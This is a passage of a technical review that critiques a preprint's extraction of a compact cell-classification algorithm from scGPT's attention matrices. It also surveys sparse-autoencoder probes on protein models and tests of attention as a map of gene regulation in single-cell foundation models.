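The claim about generic probing comes from a separate comparison with 12 splits. The embedding probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on the average of scGPT's output activations. The extracted algorithm used its ten-number vector and a readout with one hidden layer. Kendiukhov also trained a network with two hidden layers directly on the expression values.

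| Task and measure | Extracted algorithm | Embedding probe | Network on raw expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| Branch, macro-F1 | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.557 |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.468 | 0.403 | 0.504 |
| Stage, macro-F1 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.186 |
| CD4/CD8, AUROC | 0.856 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| CD4/CD8, balanced accuracy | 0.779 | 0.744 | 0.759 |
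| Monocyte/macrophage, AUROC | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.920 |
| Monocyte/macrophage, balanced accuracy | 0.865 | 0.844 | 0.863 |

The extracted algorithm scored higher than the embedding probe on all eight measures. The gains were significant on all but two, branch macro-F1 and balanced accuracy for distinguishing monocytes from macrophages. The preprint's main text lists branch macro-F1 as a significant gain, but the figure it gives comes from a different comparison. The gains ranged from about 0.01 to 0.06 and were largest for stages.

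The embedding probe was a weak baseline here, since the network using raw expression also beat it on seven of the eight measures. The probe's input may partly explain this. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the best layer for working out developmental order is about 60% of the way through a model, not at the end. The extracted algorithm was significantly better than the raw-expression network on three measures, all of them about similar cell types, and significantly worse on both stage measures.

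The pseudotime result also does not carry over to this comparison. Kendiukhov tested pseudotime against scGPT's embeddings on only one split with four donors, where ρ was 0.011 for the extracted algorithm and −0.071 for the averaged embedding. Neither value suggests a useful order. On the same split, the algorithm beat the averaged embedding on six of seven measures, but no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

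The extracted algorithm's advantage is much larger in speed than in accuracy. Preparing it took about 100 seconds, compared with 5,164 seconds to compute the embeddings. Each split then took 9 seconds instead of 159. Over 12 splits, the total was 205 seconds instead of 7,074, which is 34.5 times faster.

Kendiukhov also reports about 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters per task, with 5 to 170 for the extracted algorithm and about 172,600 to 174,700 for the embedding probe. The extracted algorithm's figures are for a reduced version with four numbers per cell and a linear readout, which needs five parameters for a yes-or-no task and 5 × 34 = 170 for the 34 stages. The timings also come from this version, which significantly beat the embedding probe on five measures, not six. By the same arithmetic, the readout of the ten-number version with the hidden layer has 834 to 2,914 parameters,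 about 60 to 200 times fewer than the probe. Neither count includes the adaptor.

### Shrinking the algorithm

The full algorithm takes up 17.5 MB, most of it for three attention matrices. One matrix has 1.44 million entries, or 5.76 MB at four bytes each. Kendiukhov scored all 96 heads to see whether a single head would be enough, chose head 5 of layer 2, and retrained the adaptor and the readouts. The resulting 5.9 MB version had no significant loss on any of the eight classification measures.

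He takes this as a sign that the knowledge is surprisingly localised in scGPT. The scan supports a weaker conclusion, that one head is enough but several others would probably have done about as well. The five best heads came from layers 0, 2 and 6, and after retraining, their correlations with developmental distance ranged only from 0.610 to 0.636. The chosen head had 0.634, and one in the first layer did very slightly better. The scan also ranked heads by their performance on the external cells that supply the benchmark, which could overstate the chosen head's performance, though probably not by much when the candidates are this close.

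The next step approximates the matrix by a sum of simple parts:

A ≈ Σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ, with k from 1 to 64

Each part, or factor, takes a weighted sum vₖ·x of the cell's expression values and adds that amount of uₖ to the features. The factor reads the genes with large weights in vₖ and writes to those with large weights in uₖ. With 64 factors, the matrix needs about 154,000 numbers instead of 1.44 million, and the whole tool shrinks to 0.73 MB. This 64-factor version was significantly worse than the single-head version on five of the eight measures but still scored higher on average than the embedding probe on all eight. The 32-factor version was significantly worse than the single-head version on six measures.

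An even smaller version keeps 16 factors with 60 read genes and 60 write genes each, or 1,920 weights in all. At 0.12 MB, it is small enough to inspect by hand, but it is no more accurate than the conventional baselines.

### What the factors do

Kendiukhov removed the 64 factors one at a time, leaving the readouts unchanged, and added up the loss of accuracy over all tasks. Four factors accounted for 66.2% of the total. To interpret them, he compared the genes they read and write with known markers of cell types:

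| Factor | Main role | Summed loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| f01 | Assigning cells to branches, with monocyte and macrophage genes | 0.430 |
| f00 | Ordering stages | 0.280 |
| f02 | Separating B cells from T and natural killer cells | 0.254 |
| f03 | Separating monocytes and macrophages from granulocytes | 0.241 |

Factor f02, for example, reads IL7R and writes HLA-DRA, a gene active in B cells. Such a pair doesn't mean that one gene controls the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, had found that attention in such models mostly reflects which genes are active together.

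The four factors matter most, but they aren't enough on their own. With the other 60 removed, balanced accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.572 for branches and from 0.435 to 0.191 for stages. Kendiukhov also tried all 15 combinations of the four. For monocytes against macrophages, f01 and f03 together gave an AUROC of 0.902, close to the 0.951 of all 64 factors, while f00, f01 and f02 gave 0.381, worse than guessing. The readout was trained on all the factors together, so removing some can distort its predictions. A retrained readout might recover much of the loss, so the losses show what the current tool relies on rather than what information the remaining factors hold.

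These tests show which factors the extracted matrix relies on, but not whether scGPT relies on the same ones. The same limit applies to a test on the ten-number vectors. When Kendiukhov moved stem cells along the direction of the myeloid branch, which includes monocytes, the share of positions that looked myeloid rose from 0 to 100%. The equivalent test for red blood cells reached 73%. Moving CD4 cells towards CD8 had no significant effect, although the tool can tell the two apart.

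### Clusters, a second map and replication

The extracted algorithm is weaker at finding branches without labels. Kendiukhov used standard software to cluster the cells of four donors, then compared the clusters with the known branches using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Raw expression scored 0.393, the hybrid version 0.387, and the cell-trained version 0.330, slightly above scGPT's own averaged embedding at 0.302. A similar test with Palantir was inconclusive because 12 of the 32 runs failed.

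Kendiukhov also applied the method to how cells signal to one another. On external data, distances in the first version's map had a correlation of 0.909 with the reference, which was 0.074 lower than a plain two-dimensional PCA achieved. Several revisions later, with 100,000 training cells from three tissues, the correlation was 0.983 and the map beat PCA by 0.006. Kendiukhov didn't train on any external cells, but he used the external score to decide whether to revise again, and a margin of 0.006 after repeated attempts could easily be luck. On a classification task, the two-dimensional map had a macro-F1 of 0.482, compared with 0.464 for PCA with two dimensions and 0.531 for PCA with six. He considers this second case less mature than the one on blood.

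The preprint has a single author, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined scGPT's predictions for blood cells with a different method but did not test the extracted algorithm. The most informative replication would use new donors, because all 88 splits of the main benchmark come from the same 15 donors.

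## What explains the extracted algorithm's lead over the embedding probe?

The extracted algorithm differs from the embedding probe in several ways. It uses scGPT's attention matrices instead of its output, its adaptor learned from labelled stages of development, and its readout is simpler. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) attributes the lead to the geometry that scGPT learned, but his equations limit how much the matrices can have contributed.

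### Two linear steps make one

The full version of the tool averages attention matrices over early, middle and late layers and takes the differences:

f(x) = B x, where B stacks A_early − A_mid on top of A_mid − A_late

B has 2,400 rows and 1,200 columns, one column for each gene. The adaptor subtracts an offset b and multiplies by a trained matrix W with ten rows:

z = W (f(x) − b) = (W B) x − W b = C x + c

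The product W B is a single matrix C with 10 rows and 1,200 columns. Each of the ten numbers is therefore an affine function of the cell's log-scale gene values, meaning a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The export contains none of the nonlinear computation in a normal run of scGPT.

Users therefore don't need the attention matrices. C and c hold 12,010 numbers, or about 0.05 MB at four bytes each, and give exactly the same output as the 17.5 MB version. Kendiukhov's smallest compressed version takes 0.12 MB and loses accuracy. This argument assumes that the adaptor has the form given in the preprint. A hidden layer in the cell-trained adaptor would invalidate the argument, but the preprint doesn't describe one.

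The same reasoning applies to the readout. In the comparison with the embedding probe, the readout had one hidden layer of 64 units:

ŷ = U s(V z + v) + u = U s((V C) x + v′) + u

Here s is the hidden layer's nonlinear function, and U, V, u and v are trained weights and offsets. V C has 64 rows and 1,200 columns, so the tool is a network that maps 1,200 gene values to 64 hidden units and then to an answer. Kendiukhov trained a network of this shape directly on raw expression as one of his baselines. The tool differs from that baseline only in that V C has a rank of at most 10, because the gene values must first be reduced to the ten numbers.

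The baseline could therefore have learned the same function as the extracted algorithm, but it learned a worse one, with an AUROC of 0.828 rather than 0.856 for distinguishing CD4 from CD8 cells. Kendiukhov writes that scGPT's geometry separates similar cell types in a way that raw-expression probes "cannot recover". This is too strong, since the baseline network can represent that separation. It is unclear why training didn't find it.

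### What a fixed matrix can change

The matrices can't supply new nonlinear features, but they can steer training. If B's columns are linearly independent, some choice of W produces any given C, so B rules nothing out. It does affect which C training reaches first. One step of gradient descent on W changes C by

ΔC = −η G BᵀB

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to C, and η is the step size. For an adaptor trained on raw expression, the change would be −η G. The factor BᵀB speeds up learning along combinations of genes that B amplifies and slows it down along those that B shrinks.

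Suppose there are only two genes, both active in T cells, and B has 1.65 on its diagonal and 1.35 elsewhere. B then multiplies the genes' sum by 3 and their difference by 0.3, so training adjusts the weight on the sum 100 times faster than the weight on the difference. This helps if the sum indicates a T cell while the difference mostly reflects RNA copies that the sequencing missed. Kendiukhov's adaptor made 120 passes through its training cells, which may be too few for the combinations with slowly adjusted weights to matter much. An optimiser that rescales its steps would weaken the effect.

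A matrix is useful in this way if it groups genes that tend to be active together, and Kendiukhov's earlier work found that scGPT's attention mostly does this. PCA also finds such groups, without a foundation model. In the 88-split benchmark, it provided much of the same benefit:

| Input to the readout | CD4/CD8, AUROC | Monocyte/macrophage, AUROC | Branch, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw expression | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
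| PCA, ten numbers | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.733 |
| scVI, ten numbers | 0.849 | 0.916 | 0.793 |
| Extracted, trained on anchors | 0.803 | 0.934 | 0.750 |
| Extracted, trained on cells | 0.867 | 0.951 | 0.828 |

PCA closes about 60% of the gap between raw expression and the cell-trained version for distinguishing CD4 from CD8 cells, and 94% for distinguishing monocytes from macrophages. A readout with 1,200 inputs can fit the peculiarities of its training donors more easily than one with ten. The anchor-trained version scored below PCA on both pairs. The cell-trained version uses the same frozen matrices, but training the adaptor differently raised its scores to the highest in the table.

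The cell-trained version separates similar types better than PCA does, and it keeps raw expression's accuracy on branches, which PCA loses. But the adaptor was trained on 34 labelled stages, while PCA used no labels.

### The missing controls

To isolate the matrices' contribution, one would keep the adaptor, its loss and its training cells the same and change only the input. Kendiukhov's donor-holdout benchmarks cover these combinations:

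| Input | Readout alone | Stage-trained adaptor, then readout |
|---|---|---|
| Raw expression | tested | not reported |
| scGPT embeddings | tested | not reported |
| scGPT attention matrices | not reported | tested |
| Random matrices | not reported | not reported |

The published comparisons therefore change the input and the training at the same time. The supplement tests readouts on two kinds of scGPT embeddings and on raw expression. It also tests readouts of different depths on the extracted numbers and measures running times. None of these experiments trains the stage adaptor on a different input. The automated search tried raw embeddings as features, but the preprint gives no matched benchmark for them.

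An adaptor trained on raw expression would show whether the tool needs any matrix. One trained on scGPT's embeddings would show whether the embedding probe lacked only the stage labels. This second adaptor would also be smaller than the published one, because an embedding has 512 entries instead of 2,400.

Replacing scGPT's matrices with random ones would test whether their content matters. A large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between cells, so it would probably perform much like raw expression. Neighbouring stages of development have similar gene activity, so almost any map that keeps similar cells together should show some developmental order. A stricter control would shuffle the gene names in the real matrices, using the same shuffle for rows and columns. This would keep the strength of every amplification but apply it to the wrong genes. If the shuffled matrices performed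 as well as the real ones, what scGPT learned about biology would have added nothing.

In the scan of single heads, several did about equally well, as one would expect if many different matrices work. But Kendiukhov reports that some of the 96 heads stood out clearly, so the choice of matrix has some effect. That effect could come from biological knowledge, or some matrices may simply shrink too many useful combinations of genes.

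A further control would replace scGPT's matrices with a table of gene correlations calculated from the adaptor's own training cells. To interpret the result, we would need to know what the exported matrices are. The preprint calls them value-projection weights, but they are 1,200 by 1,200. scGPT has eight heads, and *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), another of Kendiukhov's papers, confirms that its activations have 512 entries, so each head's value projection should be 512 by 64.

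The entries are also unlikely to be raw comparison scores between fixed gene vectors. Such a matrix would have a rank of at most 64, so the 64-factor version would be an exact copy, yet it did significantly worse on five measures. The most likely remaining candidate is attention weights, perhaps averaged over many cells. In that case, the matrices may already contain the correlations of the cells that were averaged.

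### Unequal supervision

The adaptor learned from the same ontology that supplies the pseudotime test, in which a stage's depth is its distance from the stem cell. An adaptor that learned every distance perfectly would have learned the answers to the test, although it would still have to recognise the stages in new cells. Palantir and diffusion pseudotime use no stage labels, so their lower scores don't show that the extracted algorithm represents development better.

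A fairer opponent would use the same labels. For instance, a stage classifier on raw expression can estimate depth as

depth(x) = Σ pₛ(x) · depth(s)

where pₛ(x) is the probability it assigns to stage s. A cell with a 70% chance of being three steps from the stem cell and a 30% chance of being five steps away gets a depth of 3.6. The raw-expression network was more accurate than the extracted algorithm at identifying stages, so it might also do well at this. The preprint reports no such test.

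But labels aren't enough to produce a good order. The anchor-trained version also learned from ontology distances and had the weakest pseudotime. CellTypist learned from cell-type labels, though not from distances between stages, and did little better. Kendiukhov did find a way to train the adaptor that made good use of the ontology, even if the frozen matrices contributed little.

Differences in supervision could also affect the comparison with the embedding probe. That probe learned to tell CD4 from CD8 cells using only the labels for that task. The extracted algorithm's readout used the same kind of labels, but the adaptor below it had already been trained on all 34 stages, with at most 500 cells per stage to keep common types from dominating.

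The extracted algorithm may also have benefited from donor overlap. The benchmark keeps test donors out of the readout's training data, but the adaptor's "non-overlap" rule excludes cells, not donors. The adaptor's training data appear to come from the same atlas as the test cells, Tabula Sapiens, and the preprint doesn't report whether the two groups share donors. If they do, the adaptor may have learned from other cells from the test donors, while the embedding probe was trained on none of their cells.

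Kendiukhov answers part of this criticism with the networks trained on raw expression, which did worse on similar cell types. He concludes that the gain doesn't come only from training a small network on raw input. The experiment supports this, but the raw-expression networks lacked both the matrices and the stage-trained adaptor. The comparison therefore shows that something in the extraction procedure helps with similar cell types, but not that it came from scGPT.

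### How strong was the embedding probe?

The embedding probe's hidden layers may have hurt its performance on stages, where the extracted algorithm had its largest lead. On the same 12 splits, a linear readout on four extracted numbers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.540 for stages, while the readout with a hidden layer on ten numbers reached 0.468. A larger experiment with 40 splits confirmed that hidden layers significantly worsened both stage measures. The embedding probe, which had three hidden layers, scored 0.403.

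Kendiukhov tested simpler readouts of the embeddings on only one split, where the averaged embedding scored 0.593 for stages and the extracted algorithm 0.610, a gap of 0.017 instead of 0.065. The embedding scored slightly higher on branch balanced accuracy. This is weak evidence because each measure had at most four donors. The extracted algorithm also kept larger leads on similar cell types. A fair comparison would use validation data to choose the readout separately for each input, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for SAE probes.

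Other work also suggests that scGPT's embeddings are a modest baseline. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) measured how well the embeddings separated known cell types in five datasets without further training. They compared the embeddings with Harmony (a statistical method), scVI, and keeping only the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells. Overall, the gene selection did better than scGPT's embeddings, which beat all the alternatives on only one dataset.

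Kedzierska and colleagues also compared scGPT with a randomly initialised copy. Pretraining raised the median score, but a version pretrained only on kidney cells did no better than the random copy on some datasets. Microsoft, where part of the team works, also reports that foundation models did worse than untrained versions in some cases. An untrained scGPT would also be a natural control for the extraction, because its attention matrices have the same shape as the trained model's but contain no learned biology.

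These results don't transfer directly to a trained probe. Clustering gives weight to every large difference between embeddings, including differences between laboratories or sequencing methods, which a probe can learn to ignore. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) makes a similar case against foundation models more generally.

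The embedding probe may also be weaker because it uses final-layer activations. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found that an earlier layer performed 31% better on developmental order, but it tested two other models, scFoundation and Tahoe-X1, so the result may not hold for scGPT.

Kedzierska and colleagues note that scGPT's pretraining data included Tabula Sapiens, the atlas that Kendiukhov used for testing. This overlap shouldn't favour the embeddings or the attention matrices over the other, because both come from the same pretrained model. It could give both an advantage over methods that weren't trained on data from the test donors. The benefit may be small, because Kedzierska and colleagues found no consistent gain on datasets that were in scGPT's pretraining data.

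### What to count as cost

The extracted algorithm is 34.5 times faster than the embedding probe when the probe's time includes the full run through scGPT, which takes 5,164 seconds. If the embeddings already exist, the probe takes 1,910 seconds and the extracted algorithm takes 205, so the advantage falls to about 9 times. Excluding the adaptor's preparation as well raises it to about 18 times.

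The ratio also changes with the number of splits, N:

speed advantage = (5,164 + 159 N) / (100 + 9 N)

This gives about 49 for one split, close to 34.5 for twelve, and about 18 for a very large number. None of these figures suits a biologist who has a finished classifier and new cells to label, and 34.5 understates the advantage for that user. At the reported speed, running a million new cells through scGPT would take about ten hours. The extracted algorithm would need about 12,000 multiplications per cell to compute its ten numbers, which an ordinary computer can do for a million cells in seconds.

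The lower figure of 9 is fair for a laboratory that has already computed embeddings for another purpose. A company monitoring a deployed language model is in a similar position, because the model computes the activations anyway. Even then, much of the difference comes from the readouts. The probe's network has three hidden layers and takes 159 seconds per split to train, while the extracted algorithm's linear readout takes about 2 seconds. A linear probe on the embeddings would presumably train much faster too.

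Once built, the extracted algorithm should run no faster than PCA, since both can turn 1,200 gene values into ten numbers with ten weighted sums. The reported times also leave out the search for the blood-cell geometry, which went through dozens of rejected hypotheses. People who download the finished tool can ignore that search time unless they want to extract an algorithm for a new problem.

The count of trainable parameters has a similar problem. Kendiukhov's figure of about 1,000 times fewer parameters covers only the readout. The ten-number adaptor has

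10 × 2,400 + 2,400 = 26,400

parameters, so the embedding probe, with about 172,600, has only about 6.5 times as many. Adding the readout with its hidden layer brings the ratio down to about 6.

That count is right for someone who needs only one task and has to train the adaptor. But several tasks can share one adaptor, while each needs its own embedding probe. For the benchmark's four tasks, the extracted algorithm needs about 32,000 parameters in total and the embedding probes about 693,000, or 22 times as many. Leaving the adaptor out of the count is reasonable if it comes ready-made and each new task needs only a readout.

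All these ratios also depend on using a large probe. A linear probe on a 512-number embedding needs only 513 parameters for a yes-or-no task, far fewer than the adaptor.

### How much evidence do 88 splits provide?

The main benchmark used four test donors per split and produced 352 results for the cell-trained version, so each of the 15 donors appears about 23 times on average. If the splits drew donors at random, two splits would share at least one test donor about three-quarters of the time.

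A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence remains:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number per donor, and r is the correlation between results for the same donor. With n = 352, m = 23.5 and r = 0.8, the benchmark is equivalent to about 19 independent results. The preprint doesn't report r, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

The comparison with the embedding probe is smaller. It uses 12 splits and has 40 donor results for branches and stages, but only 28 for telling monocytes from macrophages, because some donors couldn't be scored on that task. These splits also reuse donors.

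Kendiukhov could address this without new experiments by averaging each donor's results over all splits and then comparing the methods donor by donor. With 15 donors, one method would have to win for at least 12 to reach the usual 5% threshold in a sign test. The 0.06 gain on stages might well pass. The 0.01 AUROC gain for monocytes against macrophages is much less secure, especially since fewer donors contribute to it.

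## Has the approach worked in other scientific models?

Interpretability findings are easier to check by experiment in biology than in language. Biologists can change one amino acid in a protein, or silence one gene in a cell, and measure what happens, and they have spent decades collecting such results in databases. No comparable experiment can show whether a feature for negated praise is the right way to divide up hotel guests' messages. If an analysis suggests that a biological model has learned which genes control which others, researchers can check this against experiments that played no part in training the model.

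### Predicting protein function from a few measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model is trained to predict hidden amino acids in natural chains. An engineer who wants a brighter fluorescent protein makes variants of a natural one and measures how bright each is. Measurements are expensive, so labels are scarce, which is when SAE probes should be most likely to help. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) tested this on six large sets of measurements covering five proteins.

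For each set, they fine-tuned a version of the protein model ESM2 with 650 million parameters on natural relatives of the protein. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 24, averaged the features over the chain to get a vector z̄, and fitted a linear probe to the measured values y by ridge regression:

minimise Σ (y − w·z̄)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, because without it a probe with 4,096 free weights could fit 24 measurements perfectly without learning anything. The main baseline was an embedding probe, fitted the same way to the averaged activations of layer 24.

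The tests differed in how the new variants related to the training variants. Averaging the published rank correlations over the six sets gives the following results, with the SAE probe first in each cell and the embedding probe second:

| Variants in the test set | 8 training variants | 24 | 96 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
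| With amino acid changes absent from training | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Changed at positions absent from training | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.34 |
| With more changes than in training | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| Better than the natural protein, after training only on worse ones | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.19 |

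The SAE probe leads in the first four rows, though usually by less than 0.05. Tsui and colleagues also used a baseline built on ESM2's output scores, and report that the SAE probe beat both baselines in 58% of the individual comparisons. In their tables, it beat the embedding probe in 76 of 120 comparisons, lost in 31 and tied in 13. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, so the consistency of the lead is better evidence than the size of any one gap. With 24 random variants of green fluorescent protein, for example, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.26, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.10.

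Scarce labels explain only part of this advantage. On random variants, the lead almost disappears with 384 labels, as expected if the SAE mainly made up for missing data. But the lead persists when the test variants have unfamiliar changes or positions.

It is also unclear why SAE features helped here when they didn't help on the 113 language tasks. One difference is that each SAE was trained on relatives of a single protein, so its features may describe how that protein can vary. PCA fitted to the same relatives might do this too, but Tsui and colleagues didn't test it. Another problem for this explanation is that the lead on random variants was largest for green fluorescent protein, which had only 396 known relatives to train on, while some other proteins had more than 20,000.

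The task in the last row, finding proteins better than any measured so far, is closest to what an engineer wants, and both probes failed at it. The tables omit the sign of the correlations, so some of the values near zero may be negative. Tsui and colleagues' explanation for the failure is that an SAE only reorganises the information in ESM2, so it can't supply a signal that ESM2 lacks.

They also used the SAE to design proteins, by strengthening or weakening the features with the largest probe weights and letting ESM2 complete the sequence. This produced the best variant for five of the six sets and tied for the sixth. For five sets, however, the scores came from a neural network trained on the measurements rather than from laboratory tests. The remaining set has measured values for nearly all combinations of amino acids at four positions in one protein. There the best SAE design scored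 3.89, compared with 1.69 for the best design based on the embedding probe, but random mutations reached 3.61. The SAE's advantage was clearer in the average scores, which were 0.67 for the SAE, 0.33 for random mutations and 0.08 for the embedding probe. The two probes also used different search procedures, so the features may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Enzyme classes without an embedding baseline

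Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used a much larger protein model with 6 billion parameters. Its public SAE turns activations with 2,560 entries into 16,384 features, each with a description written by the language model GPT-5. The task was to sort bacterial and archaeal enzymes into 161 classes by the reactions they speed up. The researchers trained logistic regressions on 3,894 enzymes and tested them on another 974.

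| Method | First guess correct | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 64 strongest SAE features, on or off | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Strengths of all SAE features | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Both SAE inputs together | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar proteins, gave each test enzyme the class of its closest match in the training set. It found no match for 12.6% of the enzymes, and these count as errors. When it found a match, its first guess was right about 92% of the time. A laboratory could therefore use BLASTp where it finds a match and the SAE probe for the rest. By the paper's figures, this combination would put the right class in the top five for about 90% of the enzymes, the same as the best SAE probe alone.

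Hu and colleagues conclude that sparse features can match or exceed dense embeddings, but none of their baselines was a probe on the protein model's ordinary activations. The obvious choice would have been a logistic regression on the 2,560 activations. Without that comparison, the study can't separate the SAE's contribution from that of the 6-billion-parameter protein model.

In a harder test, the team removed each of the 60 largest classes from training in turn, then predicted which of seven broad groups its enzymes belong to. The SAE probe was right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the fragment counts. The features evidently carry information about enzymes unlike those in training, but this test also lacked an embedding probe, which might do equally well.

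The figures also need checking. In a breakdown by similarity to the training set, the on-or-off features have a top-five accuracy of 65.6% on 594 of the 974 test enzymes. Even if every prediction for the other 380 were right, the overall accuracy would be 79%, not the reported 88.5%.

### Reading gene regulation from attention

Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A map of these links would help biologists choose which gene to target to change a cell. The papers introducing scGPT and Geneformer, a similar model that receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, both presented attention as a way to draw this map. If gene A controls gene B, the attention between them should be strong. Kendiukhov's February 2026 evaluation tested this idea with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests on four cell types.

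Geneformer's attention reflects some biology. In early layers it tends to connect genes whose proteins interact, and in late layers it tends to connect transcription factors with their known targets. At layer 15, it separated known pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.75, and this signal remained after correcting for how similarly two genes are expressed. In a separate analysis of leukaemia cells, however, correcting for properties of the individual genes, such as their average activity, cut the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, so much of the apparent signal about gene pairs came from those individual properties.

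A useful map should also predict what happens when someone silences a gene. Kendiukhov used a public experiment on leukaemia cells in which researchers had silenced about 2,000 genes, one at a time. For each silenced gene, he ranked the other genes by their attention link to it and checked whether the genes whose activity had changed ranked highest. Ranking by attention gave an AUROC of 0.704, and ranking by the ordinary correlation between the two genes' activity gave 0.703.

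Much simpler scores did better. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between untreated cells gave an AUROC of 0.881, and average activity and the share of zero readings also scored above 0.80. These rankings are the same whichever gene the researchers silenced. If the same 50 genes out of 2,000 responded to almost every disturbance, a fixed list with those 50 at the top would have a nearly perfect AUROC in every experiment, but it wouldn't show which gene controls which.

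Kendiukhov also tested whether attention added anything to the simple scores, by fitting logistic regressions to about 560,000 pairs of a silenced gene and a possible target. The three simple scores together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. Attention gave no meaningful gain with decision trees or stricter splits of the data either.

On retinal cells, adding attention to the simple scores raised their AUROC of 0.942 by only 0.0001. Variability alone reached 0.866, compared with 0.747 for attention. Attention did beat correlation, which reached 0.658, so it would have looked like a clear success if correlation had been the only baseline.

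### Did removing the "regulatory" heads really do nothing?

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each one recovered known regulatory pairs. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 did not significantly reduce the AUROC for silenced genes, which stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Switching off the top heads did change the model's output, by 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads most aligned with known regulation contribute nothing special to predicting these effects.

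This evidence may be weaker than it looks. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for the attention in layer 13. If the scores after each ablation also came from that layer, changes to later layers could not have affected them. This would explain why switching off all 18 heads in layer 14, or the MLP in layer 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704. It could also explain why random heads mattered more. Regulatory signal is strongest in the late layers, so many of the top heads may come after layer 13, while random heads are spread over the whole model. A better test would measure, before and after ablation, how well the complete model predicts the effect of silencing a gene.

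The comparison with simple scores doesn't depend on the ablations, but it has limits too. Silencing one gene affects many others indirectly, so an accurate map of direct links could still be poor at predicting all the resulting changes. Kendiukhov acknowledges that he had no positive control, meaning a case where the method recovers known regulation. Attention also had a reliable signal for 7 of the 18 transcription factors he examined individually. The results rule out attention as a general-purpose map, but it may still have narrower uses.

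### Do features and circuits do better than attention?

The missing regulatory knowledge might have been elsewhere in the models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* describes SAEs for every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with about 82,500 working features in Geneformer and 24,500 in scGPT. In each layer, between 29% and 59% of the features matched an entry in biological databases, such as cell division or DNA repair.

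Geneformer's predictions depend on these features. When Kendiukhov zeroed 50 well-understood ones in layer 11, predictions for genes that matched a feature's description typically changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. But when he compared features with the results of the gene-silencing experiment, only 3 of 48 transcription factors produced a response specific to their known targets. At a false-positive rate of 5%, two or three would do so by chance. He had trained the first SAEs only on leukaemia cells, so he trained others on several tissues as well, but the number rose only to 5.

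The study also reports that singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, misses 99.8% of the features. However, Kendiukhov compared the features with only the 50 main directions in each layer. A generic linear probe might still find the missed features, because it can learn any direction for which it has enough labels.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) then studied how features affect one another. He switched off a feature in one layer and recorded which features changed in later layers, which gave about 97,000 links over four experiments. When both features in a link had biological labels, they shared at least one label in about 53% of cases for each model. One link ran from DNA repair to cell-division machinery, which fits the fact that damaged cells stop dividing.

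To turn these links into predictions about genes, Kendiukhov paired the main genes of the first feature with those of the second. He then tested about 282,000 pairs against the gene-silencing data. The predicted direction of change was right in 56.4% of cases, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.038. For 6% of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responding genes than expected, compared with the 5% that would pass this test by chance. Ablating a feature in Geneformer shows its causal effects within the model, but a cell need not work the same way.

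### When the whole model can't make the prediction

These failures would be unsurprising if the models hadn't learned to predict the effects of changing a gene. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) tested this on five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep-learning models.

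One task was to predict gene activity after researchers had activated two genes at once. The models trained on 100 single activations and 62 pairs, and the test set had another 62 pairs. The baseline simply added up the effects of the two single activations:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_control

Here y_A and y_B are the activity levels, on a logarithmic scale, after activating gene A or gene B alone. If a third gene has a level of 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after activating A and 2.5 after activating B, the baseline predicts 3.5 after activating both. The baseline uses no training data from gene pairs, yet every model had a substantially larger error. The models were also no better at finding pairs with a surprising joint effect than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

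A second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the training experiments. The linear baseline was

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

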